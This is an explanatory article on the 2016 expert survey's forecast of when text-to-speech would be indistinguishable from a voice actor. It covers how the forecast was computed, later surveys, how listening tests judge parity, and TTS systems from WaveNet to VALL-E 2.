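# The 2016 expert forecast of text-to-speech that cannot be told from a voice actor

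## What the researchers were asked and what date they gave

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. In 2016, a group of machine learning researchers estimated when it would read a passage so well that an expert listener could not tell it from a voice actor. The forecast computed from their answers gave a 50% chance of this happening within 9 years, by 2025.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported that figure in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, based on a survey of people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 authors they contacted, 352 (21%) responded. They answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016, before DeepMind released its neural speech generator, WaveNet, later that year.

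Most respondents (82%) worked in universities. Grace and colleagues did not mention AI in the invitation email, because people with strong views on the subject may be more likely to answer a survey about it. They hoped this would reduce the bias but could not rule it out. Respondents were somewhat more junior than the researchers who did not respond, averaging 8.6 years in the field compared with 11.1, and they had fewer citations. Grace and colleagues judged these differences small.

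The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Each respondent got four of them at random, so the people asked about text-to-speech were not chosen for expertise in speech. Forty-three people answered that question, and every date below from the 2016 survey is based on their answers.

### The item, and what "feasible" meant

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the questions. AI Impacts is the research project through which Grace and her co-author John Salvatier ran the survey. For the item called the read-aloud milestone below, the system must "Take a written passage and output a recording", and the recording must be one "that can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener." The survey designers did not say what the listener should be expert in, how long the passage should be or how many attempts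 the listener gets.

The researchers told respondents to count a task as feasible once a lab with top-level resources could get it working in under a year, whether or not any lab would want to try. The forecast can therefore be correct even if nobody had built the system by 2025, let alone sold it. If a large lab started work in the middle of 2025 and had a successful system in early 2026, the milestone was feasible in 2025. Feasibility is hard to observe, though, because a lab that could build the system might never try, and a failed product does not prove that a better-funded team would have failed too.

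Each respondent got the question in one of two forms. Twenty-four of the 43 got what the survey designers called the fixed-probabilities framing, which asked how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other 19 got the fixed-years framing, which asked how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A perfectly consistent forecaster would produce the same curve either way, but on most tasks in the survey people gave later dates under the fixed-years framing. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which form produces better forecasts, and they used both.

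For the read-aloud milestone, the group asked the fixed-probabilities question gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for a 50% chance and 15 years for a 90% chance. The group asked the fixed-years question gave median answers of a 50% chance within 10 years, 90% within 20 and 99% within 50. Both groups put the 50% chance at 2026, but the first put the 90% chance at 2031 and the second at 2036.

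Behind those medians the individuals disagreed a good deal. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, went back to the 2016 data and published the spread. For the 24 people who answered with years, it looked like this:

| Chance that the milestone is feasible | Shortest answer (years) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
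| 10% | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 10 | 10.8 | 50 |
| 90% | 5 | 9.5 | 16 | 20 | 70 |

The median in the bottom row is 16 here and 15 in the AI Impacts list, a difference too small to matter. One person thought TTS would have a 50% chance of reaching human level by 2019, and another by 2066. The 19 who answered with probabilities put the chance of success within ten years at anywhere from 10% to 100%, with the middle half between 25% and 70%. The guesses centred on the mid-2020s, but they varied so widely that the field had no shared expectation that TTS would reach human level then.

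### Why the paper says 9 years when the medians say 10

The published 9 is not the median of anybody's answers. Grace and colleagues computed it in three steps.

They began by turning each person's three answers into a smooth curve that shows the probability of success by any given year. For this they used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, which starts at zero, climbs and levels off at 100%. Two numbers fix its form: a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, the latter in years. When *k* is a whole number, the probability that the wait is over by year *t* is

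F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ) × [1 + (t/θ) + (t/θ)²/2! + … + (t/θ)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

For each respondent, they chose the *k* and *θ* that minimized the sum of squared errors between the curve and the three answers.

A respondent who gave exactly the median answers would have put the chance of reaching the milestone at 10% within five years, 50% within ten and 90% within fifteen. A gamma curve with shape 7 and scale 1.5 years comes close, giving about 5%, 50% and 87%. It is slightly off at five and fifteen years because a curve with two adjustable parameters cannot in general match three points exactly.

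Grace and colleagues then averaged the 43 curves by adding up everyone's probability for each future year and dividing by the number of people. The aggregate median is the year when the average curve crosses 50%. For the read-aloud milestone, it was 9 years away.

Averaging the curves pulls the date forward. Suppose three respondents give even-chance answers of 5, 10 and 11 years, close to the quartiles and median in the table, and each has a curve of shape 7. The median of their answers is 10 years. At nine years, their curves are at 95%, 39% and 31%, which average 55%, because the first is further above 50% than the other two combined are below it. The averaged curve reaches 50% at about 8.4 years. If the later answers were further out, averaging could push the date back instead, so the median of the averaged curve can be earlier or later than the median answer.

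Zhang and colleagues recomputed the group's curve and give its dates to a tenth of a year. It reaches a 25% chance at 2020.6, 50% at 2025.4 and 75% at 2031.7. They also drew a single curve from the median shape and median scale across respondents. This method is less sensitive to outliers and gives a narrower range between the 25% and 75% points, from 2022.7 to 2029.8, with the 50% point at 2025.8.

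The choice of method therefore moves the central date by about a year, from mid-2025 to mid-2026. A sample of 43 respondents is too small to make that difference reliable. The group's belief can fairly be summarized as "about 2025 or 2026", and the forecast is not precise enough to be judged on which of the two years is right.

### The same item in later surveys

Researchers put the read-aloud milestone to their colleagues again in 2019, 2022 and 2023.

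For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues approached researchers who had published at the 2018 editions of the same two conferences, mostly in September and October. They kept the description of the task word for word but asked when the milestone would be "achieved and made public", a change meant to make it easier to tell whether a forecast had come true. This is a stricter test than feasibility, because some lab has to do the work and show it, so it should produce later dates.

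The 20 people who answered with years gave medians of 1 year for a 10% chance, 3 years for a 50% chance and 10 years for a 90% chance, which put the 50% chance in late 2022. Combining both question forms by the 2016 method put it at 2023.2, about two years sooner than before. The median-shape-and-scale method put it at 2024.8, one year sooner.

The difference between the 2016 and 2019 dates is not evidence that researchers' beliefs changed. Zhang and colleagues argue that beliefs must have changed when a stricter question draws an earlier date. That would follow if the two dates were exact, but they were not. A quarter of the 20 said two years or less, and a quarter said ten or more. Randomly shuffling respondents between the 2016 group of 43 and the 2019 group of 38 produced a gap at least as large as the real one 69% of the time (p = 0.69).

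Eight people answered the item in both years, and their answers do not settle the matter either. Averaging their curves moves the year by which they gave a 50% chance earlier, from 2029.4 to 2026.0, while using the median shape and scale moves it later, from 2026.6 to 2029.6. The direction of the change depends on how the answers are combined, so the sample is too small to show one.

In the summer of 2022, Grace repeated the original survey with the same wording, including the wording about feasibility. Alexander compared the two rounds in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. The median respondent gave the read-aloud milestone a 50% chance by 2026 in the 2016 survey and by 2027 in the 2022 survey.

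After six years of work on synthetic speech, the forecast date had moved one year later, and the expected wait had fallen from ten years to five. Alexander compares this with two extremes. If forecasters have a real date in mind, it should stay the same until they learn something new. If they are only expressing how hard a task feels, they will say "ten years" whenever anyone asks, and the date will move one year later every year. Across all 32 milestones, the median slip was three years out of a possible six, halfway between the two extremes. The read-aloud milestone slipped by only one, so on this item the researchers look more like people with a real date in mind.

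That reading is too kind to them, I think the numbers show, and the other dates in the two rounds are the reason.

In 2016, the median respondent gave ten years as the time by which AI would have an even chance of doing 15 of the 32 tasks, including assembling any LEGO set and composing a Top 40 song. In 2022, the median answer was 2027, five years out, for 16 of the 32, including winning at poker, which a program called Pluribus had already done in 2019. The same round numbers came up so often that the answers look more like a rating of "moderately hard" than an estimate for each task. Only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part in 2016, so the one-year slip doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

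The date respondents gave in 2022 shows that they saw no breakthrough. If they had thought TTS was nearly there, they would have given an even chance by 2023 or 2024. Yet in June 2022 Zhang and colleagues wrote that the milestone might already be feasible, and that as far as they knew nobody had run the test. Researchers outside the speech field had little to go on except the impression that synthetic voices were good and getting better. Alexander still marked the item as not achieved when he graded the list in 2023.

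*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a far larger survey from October 2023, with 2,778 responses from authors at six publication venues and around 250 estimates for each task. It used the same item and definition of feasible as the 2016 survey. Respondents gave the large majority of tasks, including the read-aloud milestone, at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033.

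The typical date by which researchers gave the task an even chance was 1.92 years earlier in the late 2023 survey than in the 2022 one. This is the difference between trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the most extreme answers at both ends. The uncertainty interval runs from 0.16 years later to 3.99 years earlier, and the p-value of 0.075 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The closest task on the list, transcribing accented speech in a noisy room, moved 2.74 years earlier, with a p-value of 0.012. The average task moved by one year. Researchers in late 2023 probably expected convincing synthetic speech sooner than their colleagues had a year before, but the evidence for this one item is not quite firm.

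## How to decide whether the milestone has been met

The phrases "a written passage", "a voice actor", "an expert listener" and "can't be distinguished" in the survey item can each be interpreted in an easier or a harder way. A system could meet the easier interpretations years before the harder ones.

A passage could be one sentence or several minutes of a novel. A system only has to sound human for one sentence, but over several minutes it also has to keep a steady pace, pronounce names consistently, vary its delivery enough to hold attention, sound as if it understands the text, and signal where the narrator stops and a character starts talking. Bailly, André and colleagues (2025), in *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, list these as things to check in long readings. Participants in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* were also better at telling real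 voices from AI clones when the clips were longer.

The human reader could be anyone with a clear voice or a professional giving a performance. Audiobook narrators tend to read the narration fairly neutrally but act the dialogue, which gives a system more to imitate. Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) argue in *The State Of TTS* that many standard benchmarks set a low bar because their human readers sound monotonous. Their data only partly support this. They tested five openly available systems on three standard benchmarks, recorded by volunteer audiobook readers, and on conversational speech by professional voice actors. Three of the systems fooled listeners less often when imitating the actors, but two fooled them more often.

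The survey designers left "expert" undefined, and other researchers have set their own criteria. *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (2025) required at least eight years of specialized work in speech signal processing or clinical voice assessment, and four of its ten listeners qualified. Audio engineers and audiobook producers would be natural judges of a voice actor, but it is uncertain whether they hear more than other people. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests only that audio engineers, musicians and phoneticians may. A short practice session is probably no substitute for their experience. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not improve their ability to identify those voices.

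"Can't be distinguished" might apply to a typical passage or to every passage. A system that reads nineteen pages perfectly but mispronounces a surname on the twentieth would meet the first standard but not the second. Human readers make mistakes too, but studios edit them out before release.

Put together, the easier and harder meanings give a lenient and a strict reading of the item:

| Phrase | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
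|---|---|---|
| A written passage | A sentence or short paragraph of plain prose | Several minutes, including dialogue and changes of mood |
| A voice actor | Any competent human reader | A professional performing the text |
| An expert listener | Attentive ordinary listeners, taken as a group | People trained to judge recorded speech, taken one by one |
| Can't be distinguished | Accuracy close to guessing on typical passages | Accuracy close to guessing on hard passages too, with no picking of the best output |

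The lenient reading stretches the wording by substituting ordinary listeners for experts, but it is useful for ruling systems out. A system that fails it in a fair test will almost certainly fail the strict reading too, because an audio engineer listening to a whole chapter can hear a difference that the public can hear in one sentence. Passing the lenient reading does not show that a system would pass the strict one.

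Because "feasible" allows a lab up to a year of work, the milestone's date can fall up to a year before anyone demonstrates a successful system. Researchers also need time to run listening tests and write them up, so a paper published in 2026 may describe a system from 2025. The year should be counted back from when the system worked rather than from the paper's publication.

### Ratings, comparisons and discrimination tests

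Speech researchers mostly use rating tests. In a mean opinion score (MOS) test, as *TTSDS2* (2025) describes it, listeners hear clips one at a time and rate each from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). In a comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) test, they hear two clips and rate how much better or worse one sounds than the other, from −3 to +3. In a discrimination test, listeners instead say which clips are human and which synthetic, and someone who guesses will be right half the time.

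Only the discrimination test measures whether listeners can tell synthetic speech from a voice actor, which is what the milestone is about. Ratings don't measure this, because a listener can give a clip 4.5 out of 5 and still know that a machine made it.

CMOS catches differences that MOS misses, because the listener has both clips in mind at once. In *NaturalSpeech*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran both tests on VITS, an earlier TTS system, using 50 sentences and 20 judges for each. On MOS, VITS scored 4.49 and the human recordings 4.52, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.24). On CMOS, the judges put VITS 0.19 points below the recordings, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0003). Someone who ran only the MOS test could have claimed that VITS had reached human parity, meaning that listeners rate synthetic and human speech alike.

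Even so, CMOS measures preference. Varadhan and colleagues think raters comparing a synthetic clip with a human one tend to reward similarity to the human clip and overlook small digital flaws they would notice if they were listening for a machine.

Discrimination tests come in two forms. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), listeners heard a real recording and a synthetic version of the same text, in random order, and picked the real one. Their accuracy is simply the share of pairs they get right. This form works best when the synthetic voice is a clone of the same speaker, because otherwise the listener is also comparing two people. Varadhan and colleagues instead played clips singly and had listeners label each one human or synthetic. Accuracy then has to take in both kinds of clip:

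accuracy = (share of human clips called human + share of synthetic clips called synthetic) / 2

Listeners in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* were right about 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, which averages to an accuracy of 64.1%. Averaging the two rates matters because some people call nearly everything human. A listener who called every clip human would be right about all the real clips and none of the clones, and would score 50%, the same as guessing.

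Leaving out the human clips can make a system look much better than it is. Varadhan and colleagues tested StyleTTS 2, an open system whose developers had reported a CMOS of +0.28 against human recordings. Listeners judged its clips to be human 61% of the time, which would look like a pass on its own, but they judged real recordings to be human 78% of the time. They therefore identified 78% of the human clips and 39% of the synthetic ones correctly, for an average accuracy of 58.5%.

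A score far below 50% is not quite a pass either, because listeners who consistently mistake the synthetic voice for the real one can still hear a difference between them.

### How many judgments a test needs

Whether 58% is different from guessing depends on the number of judgments. If listeners are right 58 times out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 68%, using the Clopper–Pearson method. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the methods for paired choices. The interval includes both 50% and 65%, so the test has not shown whether listeners can tell. If they were right 580 times out of 1,000, the interval would be about 55% to 61%, which would clearly show that they can tell some of the time.

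To show that listeners can't tell, researchers must first decide how small an advantage over guessing they are willing to ignore. Suppose they choose 55% as the limit, and listeners score exactly 50% over *n* independent trials. The one-sided 95% upper bound on accuracy is approximately

0.50 + 1.645 × √(0.25/n)

and it drops below 0.55 when *n* reaches 271. That is the number for a result of exactly 50%, which researchers can't count on. People who are purely guessing will score a little above 50% about half the time, and 271 trials will then be too few. For an 80% chance of clearing a system that listeners truly cannot detect, a test needs about 620 trials.

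The trials also have to be independent, because 271 judgments by one person, or of one clip, describe only that person or clip. A group average can also hide an expert who can tell the difference. If nine experts guess and a tenth is right 95% of the time, the group's accuracy is 54.5%, which is under the limit. The strict reading therefore requires hundreds of trials for each expert. At five minutes a passage, 271 trials take more than 22 hours of listening per person.

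Many claims of human parity use an easier standard. Tan and colleagues define human-level quality as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores of synthetic and human speech on a given set of sentences. Under this definition, a smaller test is easier to pass. If listeners are right in 14 out of 20 trials (70%), the result is still not significant at the usual 5% level. Tan and colleagues guard against this by requiring at least 50 sentences, more than 20 native-speaking judges and an average CMOS close to zero, but they don't specify how close. Cooper and colleagues advise reviewers to be wary when researchers call two systems equivalent because a test found no significant difference, and to check that the test was rigorous enough to detect one.

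### Faults that flatter the machine, and one that doesn't

Careless listeners make synthetic speech look better in a discrimination test. Someone who clicks at random is right half the time, the same score listeners would get if the synthetic speech were perfect. If attentive listeners are right 65% of the time and a third of the panel clicks at random, the panel as a whole is right 60% of the time. Cooper and colleagues recommend screening online raters for this reason. Varadhan and colleagues recruited 135 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, made them hear every clip to the end and tracked their response times. A panel may be careless if it does little better than chance on clips that other listeners find easy.

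Inexperience has a similar effect, and some researchers choose inexperienced listeners on purpose. *Beyond the Benchmark* used three entry-level annotators so that familiarity with the flaws of synthetic speech would not affect their answers. This is a reasonable way to find out what would fool the public, but an expert listener's judgment of the milestone would depend largely on that familiarity.

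The choice of test material also matters. A company's demonstration page may contain the best of many attempts, and a reader can't tell how many there were. Listeners may also miss faults in ordinary sentences that they would notice in names, numbers or dialogue. Cooper and colleagues note that harder test sentences can reveal differences between systems, and Bailly and colleagues call for difficult passages in tests of long readings. A paper that doesn't explain how its authors chose the clips is weak evidence of parity.

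As synthetic speech improves, MOS ratings level off near the top of the scale and no longer separate one strong system from another, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a ceiling effect. Listeners also tend to use the whole scale however good or bad the clips are, a bias that Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) study in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. A strong system rated among weak ones gets nearly full marks, as do the human recordings, but the same audio may score lower among other strong systems. Cooper and colleagues therefore say that a MOS means little by itself and that nobody should compare scores from different papers.

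According to Bailly and colleagues, listeners' ratings of isolated sentences in the latest round of the Blizzard Challenge, a long-running comparison of TTS systems, no longer separated current systems from human recordings, but closer comparisons of the same sentences still exposed weaknesses. They also object to treating a recording as the gold standard for human speech, because people adjust their speech to suit the listener. That is a fair criticism of tests for conversational systems, but it has little force here because the survey item is about a recording.

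Recording noise usually makes the synthetic voice easier to detect. All three listeners in *Beyond the Benchmark* said they had used background and channel sounds, such as other people talking or the beeps around air traffic control messages, which were present only in the real recordings. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), every participant correctly classified the same six recordings, all of them real and containing background noise, mouth clicks and "ums". A listener who identifies the human by room noise has not judged the quality of the synthetic voice. A fair test would record the actor in a studio, match the loudness of the clips and ask listeners afterwards which cues they used.

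Researchers already have an international standard for testing long readings. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecoms standards, published *Recommendation P.85* in 1994. It describes how to have listeners judge the quality of devices that produce speech. In March 2013, ITU added an appendix on audiobook reading, covering the speech material, rating scales and test procedure. Longer tests are also practical. The Mozilla Foundation's *Choice of Voices* used crowdsourcing to evaluate 18 TTS voices for listening that lasts several minutes. Both methods measure quality, but listeners can find a voice pleasant without mistaking it for an actor's. A good test of the strict reading would play listeners long passages, as these methods do, and ask whether each voice is human or synthetic, as a discrimination test does.

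### How people have graded the item so far

The published verdicts are judgment calls by people outside speech research. Katja Grace said in 2020 that reading aloud seemed to be "coming along to my very non-expert ear" and that she knew almost nothing about it.

Patrick Levermore (2023) of Rethink Priorities graded all 32 milestones in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* and marked this one false. The post gives only the verdicts, and the reasons are in a separate appendix. Levermore calls the judgments a little subjective and thinks they probably undercount the milestones met, since they include only what labs had disclosed. He compared what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, with the forecasts for five and a half years, to account for the year allowed in the survey's definition of "feasible".

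The verdict did not reflect badly on the forecasters, because Levermore rounded down to the nearest probability they had stated and so scored the item as a 10% forecast of something that had not happened. Alexander judged the milestone "not achieved" later that year, when the forecast still had three years left to run.

The two graders also describe the task differently in their tables. Levermore has "Read aloud better than humans", while Alexander has a recording "indistinguishable from a human". A voice that is clearer and steadier than any person's could be better than a human reader's and still be easy to identify, and an indistinguishable voice need not be better than anyone's. Alexander's phrase is closer to the survey item but leaves out both the voice actor and the expert, which makes the task easier. Both phrases may just be short labels, written with the full wording in mind. But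 a grader who took them literally would run a preference test for Levermore's and apply something like the lenient reading for Alexander's.

### What one outcome can say about a 50% forecast

Levermore scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The forecast for the 50% date scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone arrives by then, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² both equal 0.25.

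A set of 50% dates can be checked, because about half the events should come before their dates and half after. Alexander checked the 2016 list this way and found that the experts' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. This check doesn't work for a single milestone.

The probabilities further from 50% are more informative. The median respondent who answered in years gave the read-aloud milestone a 90% chance by 2031. That forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01 if the milestone is feasible by then and 0.81 if it isn't. The 10% and 90% answers imply an 80% chance that the milestone becomes feasible between 2021 and 2031, so a date outside those years would count against the forecast much more than a date within them that misses 2026.

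The most useful measure of the central date's accuracy is its error in years. If the milestone became feasible in 2024, for example, the median answer of 2026 would be two years too late, an error of one fifth of the ten-year wait that respondents expected. If a fair test has not yet shown success, we can give only a minimum error, which grows as time passes. The lenient and strict readings can have different dates, so the forecast can have two different errors.

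## From WaveNet to parity on single sentences, 2016 to 2024

In the spring of 2016, engineers had two main ways to make a computer read aloud. In concatenative synthesis, software joins short pieces of recorded speech into new sentences, and the joins are often audible. In statistical parametric synthesis, a model predicts numbers that describe the pitch and the shape of the vocal tract for about every five milliseconds of speech, and a program called a vocoder turns those numbers into sound. Parametric voices take up less storage and are easier to modify, but they tend to sound muffled.

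*WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) reports listeners' ratings of US English speech on the five-point MOS scale. A parametric voice scored 3.67, a concatenative voice 3.86 and recordings of the human speaker 4.55. The survey respondents probably knew synthetic voices like these from their phones.

### How WaveNet generates speech

DeepMind published WaveNet in September 2016, less than three months after the survey closed. A digital recording is a long list of numbers, called samples, and the recordings WaveNet learned from had 16,000 of them per second. Earlier systems relied on simplifying assumptions about how a voice produces sound. WaveNet drops nearly all of them and predicts each sample from the ones before it:

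p(x) = ∏ p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here x is the whole recording and x_t is the sample at position t. The equation holds for any sequence, but estimating each term is hard. WaveNet does this with a neural network.

The network processes earlier samples through layers of causal convolutions. A convolution combines nearby values using a small set of learned weights, called a filter, and a causal one uses only values from the past. If the filter covers two adjacent values, each extra layer lets the network take in just one more sample, so covering a hundredth of a second would take about 160 layers. Van den Oord and colleagues got round this by dilating the filters, which means leaving gaps between the values they combine. The first layer combines neighbours, the next combines values two apart, then four, and so on up to 512. A layer with dilation *d* adds *d* samples to the span, so ten layers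 cover

1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1,024 samples

or 64 milliseconds. Repeating the block of ten layers lengthens the span, which was 240 milliseconds in the voices they tested. That is still only two or three speech sounds.

For each new sample, the network gives a probability to every possible value. Ordinary audio allows 65,536 values, so van den Oord and colleagues reduced them to 256 levels, spaced more finely for quiet sounds than for loud ones. The program picks a level at random according to the probabilities and adds it to the recording.

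When van den Oord and colleagues trained a WaveNet on speech without any text, it produced smooth babble of non-existent words, with breathing and mouth noises. To make it produce specific words, they added a second input of features that other software had derived from the text, such as the current speech sound, the stress on the syllable and its position in the phrase. They also supplied a pitch curve predicted by a separate model. Without it, WaveNet sometimes stressed the wrong word, probably because the 240 milliseconds of preceding audio it used were too short to track pitch across a sentence.

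Eight native speakers recruited online rated each clip. The test used 100 sentences that were not in the training data, and professional speakers read the human versions.

| Speech | MOS, US English | MOS, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Concatenative | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Human recordings | 4.55 | 4.21 |

WaveNet cut the gap between the best synthetic voice and human recordings from 0.69 to 0.34 points in English, and from 0.42 to 0.13 in Mandarin. Some of the remaining English gap may come from the 256 levels, since human recordings reduced to the same levels scored 4.46. Listeners also compared pairs of clips, but both clips were always synthetic, so nobody compared WaveNet directly with a human recording.

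WaveNet generated samples one at a time, which was very slow. In *Parallel WaveNet*, van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017) timed an improved version that needed 24,000 samples for each second of audio but produced only 172 a second on one graphics processor. A second of speech therefore took about 140 seconds to generate, and a five-minute passage would have taken nearly 12 hours. This was too slow for a voice assistant, but it did not matter for the read-aloud milestone, which has no time limit. The team then trained a second network to produce all the samples at once, using the original WaveNet to score its output. The new network ran more than 20 times faster than real time, and Google used it in its Assistant.

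### Tacotron 2 and the side-by-side test

WaveNet still needed other software to analyse the text. Wang, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues trained a single network to go straight from written characters to speech (*Tacotron*, 2017). It scored 3.82 in US English, but its last step, a standard formula for turning the network's output into sound, left audible flaws. Shen, Pang and colleagues replaced that formula with a modified WaveNet to make Tacotron 2 (*Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, December 2017).

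Tacotron 2 uses two networks. The first takes in letters and predicts a mel spectrogram, a chart of the speech's energy in each of 80 frequency bands, measured at 12.5-millisecond intervals. An attention mechanism tracks the position in the text so that the network rarely skips or repeats words. The second network, WaveNet, turns the chart into audio. Both learned from 24.6 hours of speech by one professional speaker, with numbers in the transcripts already written out as words.

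At least eight online raters scored each of 100 test sentences. Tacotron 2 averaged 4.53 and the human speaker 4.58, a difference within the margin of error. The original Tacotron scored 4.00 in the same test but 3.82 in its own paper, which shows why scores from different papers can't be compared directly.

Shen and colleagues then played raters the synthetic and human versions of the same sentences side by side. Tacotron 2 scored 0.27 points below the human on CMOS, with a margin of error of about 0.16. Judging by raters' comments, the main reason was occasional mispronunciations. The consistent preference for the human is evidence that listeners could hear a difference at least some of the time, so Tacotron 2 fell short of parity even with single sentences and ordinary listeners.

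Tacotron 2 did worse on unfamiliar text. Shen and colleagues ran it on 100 sentences from another team's test set and checked the output themselves. They found mispronunciations in six sentences and unnatural rhythm, stress or pitch in 23, which would be too many errors for a professional voice actor. On 37 news headlines its MOS fell to 4.15, and it had particular trouble with names.

### Three claims of parity

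Over the next few years, researchers claimed human-level speech for several systems. VITS, published in 2021, matched human recordings on MOS but not in a side-by-side test. PnG BERT, also from 2021, reached human level on a private dataset. In May 2022, Tan and colleagues reported that NaturalSpeech had matched human recordings in a side-by-side test on a public dataset.

That dataset, LJSpeech, has 13,100 clips, averaging under seven seconds each, of one woman reading out-of-copyright books for LibriVox, a volunteer audiobook project. During training, NaturalSpeech learns to compress her speech into a simpler code and to rebuild the audio from it. It also learns to predict that code from text, because text is its only input when it reads something new. Much of the design is meant to make the code easier to predict. For example, Tan and colleagues first trained the part that processes the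 text on 200 million written sentences.

Twenty judges compared each of 50 sentences with the human version. The average score was −0.01, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.69). This met Tan and colleagues' definition of human-level quality. A test of the same size had detected VITS's deficit, so the small size of the test doesn't explain the result.

Tan and colleagues also let the judges leave out human recordings with an odd rhythm, which made the test harder for the machine. With those recordings included, NaturalSpeech scored 0.09 points above the human recordings. The researchers did not claim that it could replace human readers, and they left expressive voices and long audiobook passages to future work.

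A year later, Li, Han and colleagues (2023) reported an even better result on the same voice in *StyleTTS 2*. Any sentence can be read well in many ways, and their system starts by choosing one. It uses a process called diffusion to refine a short list of random numbers, in a few steps, into a description of a suitable style for the text, including speed, stress and melody. Other networks then produce audio in that style. Training includes an automated version of a discrimination test, in which a separate network learns to distinguish synthetic speech from real recordings and the speech generator is adjusted to make this harder.

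Native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, gave StyleTTS 2 a score 0.28 points above the human reader of LJSpeech (p = 0.021). Li and colleagues used a scale from −6 to +6, twice the usual width, so the difference is roughly 0.14 points on the usual scale. On VCTK, a dataset of 109 people with various accents reading non-narrative text, the difference was −0.02, effectively a tie.

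Li and colleagues suspect that the machine was rated more natural than the person it learned from because the clips put her at a disadvantage. She was reading whole chapters, and a tone that suits the middle of a story can sound strange in a sentence heard alone. The tie on VCTK, where the sentences aren't part of a story, fits this explanation.

The two LJSpeech results are also hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues' raters preferred StyleTTS 2 to NaturalSpeech by 1.07 points and to the human by only 0.28. Subtracting one score from the other would put NaturalSpeech about 0.8 points below the human on their scale, or 0.4 on the usual one, whereas Tan and colleagues had found a tie. The subtraction is rough, because the comparison with NaturalSpeech used only 20 demonstration clips supplied by its developers. Still, a tie with the human in one laboratory's test did not guarantee a tie in another's.

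In June 2024, *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) claimed parity on a harder task: imitating a speaker absent from the model's training data, using a sample as short as three seconds. NaturalSpeech had trained on nearly 24 hours of the voice it imitated.

It does this by treating speech like text. An audio compressor turns the sample into a sequence of codes, eight for each step of about 13 milliseconds. A language model takes the codes, the transcript of the sample and the new text, and continues the sequence much as a chatbot continues a sentence. The language model produces the first code of each step, a second model fills in the other seven, and a decoder turns the result into sound. The original VALL-E sometimes failed to follow the text, and making its choices more predictable could send it into an endless loop. VALL-E 2 checks whether a code has come up too often in the last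 few steps and, if so, picks again from the full range of possible codes.

Twenty native speakers of American English, again recruited online, compared VALL-E 2's output with real recordings. The model scored 0.03 points higher than the recordings on 40 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection taken from LibriVox audiobooks. It scored 0.21 points higher on 60 clips from VCTK, using three-second samples.

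The VCTK result is weaker evidence than the LibriSpeech result, because the original VALL-E also scored above the human on VCTK, by 0.03 to 0.14 points depending on the length of the sample. The same system scored 0.27 points below the human on LibriSpeech, so VCTK is probably too easy a test. For the LibriSpeech result, however, Chen and colleagues used fewer than the 50 sentences Tan and colleagues recommend and gave no margin of error. They also limit their claim to these two datasets.

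### How the claims compare with the milestone

| System | Human reader | Clips | Listeners | Synthetic score relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacotron 2 (2017) | Professional speaker | Single sentences | Online raters | −0.27 |
| NaturalSpeech (2022) | LibriVox volunteer | About 7 seconds on average | Native speakers | −0.01 |
| StyleTTS 2 (2023) | The same volunteer; VCTK readers | Short clips | Native speakers, online | +0.28 and −0.02 (on a scale twice as wide) |
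| VALL-E 2 (2024) | LibriVox volunteers; VCTK readers | 4 to 10 seconds on LibriSpeech | Native speakers, online | +0.03 and +0.21 |

The human speakers became easier to match after 2017. WaveNet and Tacotron 2 were compared with professionals whose recordings belonged to Google, while the three later systems were compared with speakers from public datasets, mostly volunteers. Using public data made the work easier for other laboratories to check, but none of the three parity claims involved a professional voice actor. One of Li and colleagues' raters thought the LJSpeech reader sounded professional, so the standard may not have dropped much for that voice.

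None of the teams selected listeners for expertise, and the audio would have limited what an expert could hear. A digital recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. LibriSpeech, at 16,000 samples a second, has nothing above 8,000 hertz, and LJSpeech, at 22,050, has nothing above about 11,000. A studio recording of an actor keeps the higher frequencies, which make sounds like "s" crisper and give an expert more chances to notice a flaw.

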